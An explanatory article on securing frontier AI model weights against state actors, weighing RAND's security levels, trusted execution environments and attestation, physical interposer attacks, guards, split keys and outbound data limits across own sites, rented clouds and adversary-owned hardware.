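A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. An SL4 system "can likely" stop most standard state operations, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

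RAND's SL4 requires confidential computing that meets three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks, which RAND noted GPUs did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE may run only audited and signed code that outputs only the model's answers. Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus from their threat models, so TDX or SEV-SNP alone does not meet the requirement for physical protection.

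For models in public use at SL5, RAND wants a new kind of device, similar to the hardware security modules that protect banks' keys. It would hold the weights themselves in a tamperproof enclosure, and its hardware would have no way to output them. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

### Developers' security since 2024

Much of the later work concerns SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, are helping to develop a roadmap and a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in March 2026 and contains 43 controls, which build on the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Its target date for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. This version covers buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan them years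 in advance. Current commercial chips do not yet meet SL5, and an AI chip that did would also need tamper protection around its cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach that level. He now expects AI models to help attackers with fewer resources too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to research ideas. A TEE could do little to protect these ideas, since an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

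It is harder to find out how secure the developers are today. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force gave a personal estimate because the information was not public, and also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop states. *After Mythos*, from the US think tank IAPS, likewise describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. Although these judgements come from outsiders, they agree with each other.

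*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a group of unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, but a TEE would not have blocked this route because it cannot distinguish a stolen or shared login from a legitimate one.

A white paper by Anthropic sets out principles for running a model inside TEEs. The design also includes a procedure for delivering the model and a protected environment for building the enclave's code, so the company treats the enclave as one part of a larger system. Publishing the design does not mean the company claims to have stopped a state.

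### The argument against relying on attestation

The case against trusting an enclave with the weights has four premises:

1. A state can get brief access to a machine that passes attestation, or can own one.
2. Attacks within a hobbyist's budget break such machines, and a state can do more.
3. Breaking the machine yields the weights or their key.
4. Other controls do not reliably prevent this.

The usual conclusion, that attestation cannot be the only barrier, follows from the first three premises alone. The claim about other controls matters for the stronger conclusion that an enclave cannot keep the weights from a state even with the usual protections around it. A developer could accept the weaker conclusion, hire guards, and still reasonably reject the stronger one.

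### Reaching a machine

A state can easily buy a server with TDX or SEV-SNP, through a front company if necessary. But a developer can refuse to send weights to any processor not on an approved list, so the state's harder task is getting access to a listed machine in a guarded building.

RAND's list of physical attacks, which ends in mid-2024, contains no case of a state fitting an interposer to a server, but this is weak evidence that no state has done so. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. De Meulemeester and colleagues name insiders, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways to reach a server, and something similar to each has been documented or credibly reported.

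Attackers can use insiders or impostors to get physical access to guarded computers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to reach computers with no internet connection. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic carried it into the plant on a USB device, after the operation had set up several front companies to get him inside. At a London branch of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers on computers. They were trying to steal money, but what they did closely resembles installing an interposer, because they entered a guarded office on a pretext and left something behind.

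A state could attack a TEE through its supply chain, because customers have to trust the manufacturer. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read dozens of countries' messages for decades. RAND describes stealing a signing key for widely used infrastructure, such as Intel's, as an attack that only very well-resourced groups could manage. A state with the right vendor key would not need an interposer. No public evidence suggests that a state has stolen Intel's or AMD's attestation keys.

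Governments have used force and pressure to get into data centres and devices. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In a milder case, US border officers detained a NASA engineer and pressured him into letting them search his work phone. Neither case involved a court ordering a cloud provider to open a running server, and there is no known precedent for such an order. The worry about one rests on the power that governments plainly have over companies on their territory.

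The premise is only that a state *can* get access. These cases make it very likely that a determined state can, but they do not show how often an attempt would succeed at a well-run site.

### From the machine to the weights

A spy who installs an interposer in someone else's server must also take over its host, so it is a little misleading to describe the attack as within "a hobbyist's budget".

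But a state is the attacker most likely to manage both. RAND assumes that capable states have access to several undisclosed software flaws at any time. These states also reuse the methods they develop, so each further attack costs far less than the first. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a state with a fraction of that budget could easily afford the research that DDRop's $159 figure doesn't include.

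A defender could try to keep the weights in the memory inside a GPU's package, out of the interposer's reach. RAND considers attacks on protected hardware difficult but within the ability of skilled states, and lists drilling, acid, freezing and lasers among the tools. Its examples concern security chips and processors rather than GPUs with stacked memory, so it is uncertain how well these tools would work on such GPUs. A state would probably attack the CPU instead, since methods for doing so are public.

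RAND's condition that the key stay inside the TEE removes the key server that an attacker could deceive, but the developer still relies on attestation to decide which machine to trust with the weights. A forged attestation therefore works when the weights are loaded. Afterwards, the key is in the confidential virtual machine's memory, which on current servers is stored in the modules that DDRop attacks.

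The claim that a break yields the weights is still an inference. It seems sound for the servers on sale now, but it would weaken if vendors sold processors that detect old data in memory.

### Guards, split keys and limits on outgoing data

At SL4, RAND asks for enough guards and electronic systems that one or two people can't reach the servers holding the weights without further approval. At SL5, the guards are armed, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect every device in the isolated network, for example once a week, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. An inspection could find an interposer if staff opened the servers and checked the memory slots, but an attacker who installed one just after an inspection could have days to use it.

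Ordinary sites are much less secure than this. RAND describes robbers who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data facility and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there within two years. Cameras help identify an intruder afterwards, but a technician fitting an interposer may look like one replacing a memory module. Attackers can also take over the cameras, as activists did with a large number of Verkada cameras.

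Splitting the key prevents any single employee from releasing it. In the simplest version, one person holds a random number *A* and another holds *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where *K* is the key. Either number alone reveals nothing about *K*, but anyone with both can compute *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*. This is a good defence against a bribed administrator, but it does not protect the key on a compromised machine, because the machine has to combine the two numbers to decrypt the weights.

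A developer could instead split the weights across several servers, so that an attacker would have to compromise more machines to steal the whole model. But those servers are often in the same rack, and RAND warns that in some model designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

*Lists of approved processors* exclude the state's own server, but not a listed one that somebody has tampered with.

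*Limits on outgoing data* slow theft because the weights are large. RAND suggests that at SL4 the hardware should let out no more than, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief would need 20 years to copy everything. But a usable copy may be smaller. At four bits per weight, the model is 500 GB and would take ten years to copy, and copying a quarter of that version would take two and a half years. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

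A limit on outbound data is a strong defence against someone who steals the weights over the network, but it does not protect the key. At 50 GB a year, about 1,600 bytes can leave every second, so a 32-byte key can leave in about a fiftieth of a second. If the key is stolen, the limit helps only if the encrypted weights are also behind it. A thief inside the building could also carry the data out on a disk, which guards would have to prevent.

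The limit also restricts ordinary use. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1,600 bytes a second allows about 400 tokens a second, which is very little for a public service. The developer could run many servers, each with its own limit, but an attacker who controlled several could combine their allowances. This may be why some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

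None of these controls is reliable by itself, but several fail for different reasons, and RAND's independent layers rely on that difference. Memory encryption and attestation should count as one layer here because one interposer can defeat both. Having a guard search the technician and limiting the network connection are each separate layers.

### One machine in ten thousand

A popular model runs on many servers, and an attacker may need only one of them (or one group, if the model is too large for a single server). Suppose that each of *n* machines has a probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is

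1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Machines | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is already demanding. Four independent layers would reach it if each failed one time in ten. To keep the risk for 10,000 machines at 1%, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about one in a million.

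These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of *p* and compromises are not independent. If all the machines are in one well-guarded building, the same guards protect them all, and the chance of losing at least one may be much lower than 63%. If they share a flaw, such as an unpatched error in the TDX module, an attacker may be able to compromise them all at once. A state will also look for the site with the worst guards or the most easily bribed technician rather than choose at random, so adding one weak site can raise the risk more than adding a thousand machines to a strong one.

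### What a TEE takes away from a state

TEEs are still useful against a state despite these attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that a working TEE protects data even from a compromised operating system. It therefore closes two routes that don't require physical access: hacking the host from abroad and using an administrator's password. The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step in protecting weights, though they disagreed about much else.

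Only seven of the 38 attack routes in that study fall under unauthorized physical access. The other 31 include bribery and copying a model's behaviour by asking it many questions, and a TEE cannot block all of them. The count does not measure risk, but it shows that a state has many options that do not require sending anyone to a data centre.

Sending someone to the site is also riskier than hacking remotely. Police can arrest a technician carrying an interposer, and the technician may then identify their employer. RAND notes that states can reduce this risk by anonymously hiring local criminals for simple break-ins, though criminals may struggle to get into a well-guarded server room.

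This advantage holds only if the developer installs fixes promptly and accepts only listed processors. Prompt fixes matter because Fabricked and the worst of the flaws that Google found in TDX could be exploited with software alone. If the developer accepted unlisted processors, a state could use a key from its own server without going near the developer's machines.

A state probably has easier ways to steal weights from a company at SL3 than using an interposer. If a copy of the weights is on a researcher's laptop, the strength of the enclave in the data centre hardly matters. An enclave becomes worth attacking once the developer has blocked the easier routes.

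### Three places to run the model

Whether the other controls help depends on whose machine it is:

| Control | Developer's own site | Rented cloud | Hardware the adversary owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and inspections | Answer to the developer | Answer to the provider | Answer to the adversary |
| Split keys | Stop a lone insider from releasing the key | The same | No help once the developer releases the key |
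| Approved processors | Exclude outside machines | The same, if the provider keeps honest records | Help only if the developer refuses to list the machine |
| Limits on outgoing data | Work if the encrypted file is behind them too | Weak if the provider stores the file | None, since the adversary can replace the cables |

At the developer's own site, the company that wants to protect the weights also controls physical access, purchasing and the host. The TEE mainly protects the weights from the company's own administrators and from intruders on its network. A state has to get past the security staff and then the enclave. The weaker conclusion still holds, since the enclave would not be enough without those staff, but the stronger one is unproven because the published attacks don't show how well good security staff would do.

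The developer can also cut the most sensitive machines off from outside networks, as RAND recommends for training and some research at SL5. RAND would let no more than 50 GB a month leave such a network. At that rate, a four-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model could leave in ten months, so the protection would depend largely on the people who review every transfer. Isolating the machines does not work for a model that answers the public's questions.

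In a rented cloud, the provider controls the building and the host, and often stores the encrypted weights. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, and wanted the developer's hardware to have at least its own room. If the attacker is a foreign state with no influence over the provider, a large cloud company may still guard its buildings better than a young AI company could.

Weights are much less safe if the provider's own government wants them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider has too much to lose by attacking an enclave. That argument works for an attack the provider chooses to make, but it is far less convincing for one that a government orders and keeps secret, since the provider may have no choice and customers may never hear of it. The developer would then be relying on the enclave alone, and current enclaves are not secure enough for that, so the choice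 of country matters as much as the choice of processor.

An adversary can own the hardware if a developer installs its model at the site of a customer who is, or later becomes, an adversary. The Myanmar case shows how a data centre can change hands in a day. The adversary then controls the host, and the site's guards keep the developer out. It has unlimited time and can damage as many machines as it takes to perfect an attack method.

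Current TEEs cannot protect the weights from a state that has taken over the hardware. The developer's last effective control is deciding whether to send the weights. The developer can stop sending new versions when it learns of a takeover, but it cannot recall weights that a machine has already decrypted. The sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5 would address this problem, because it would have to resist an owner trying to open it.
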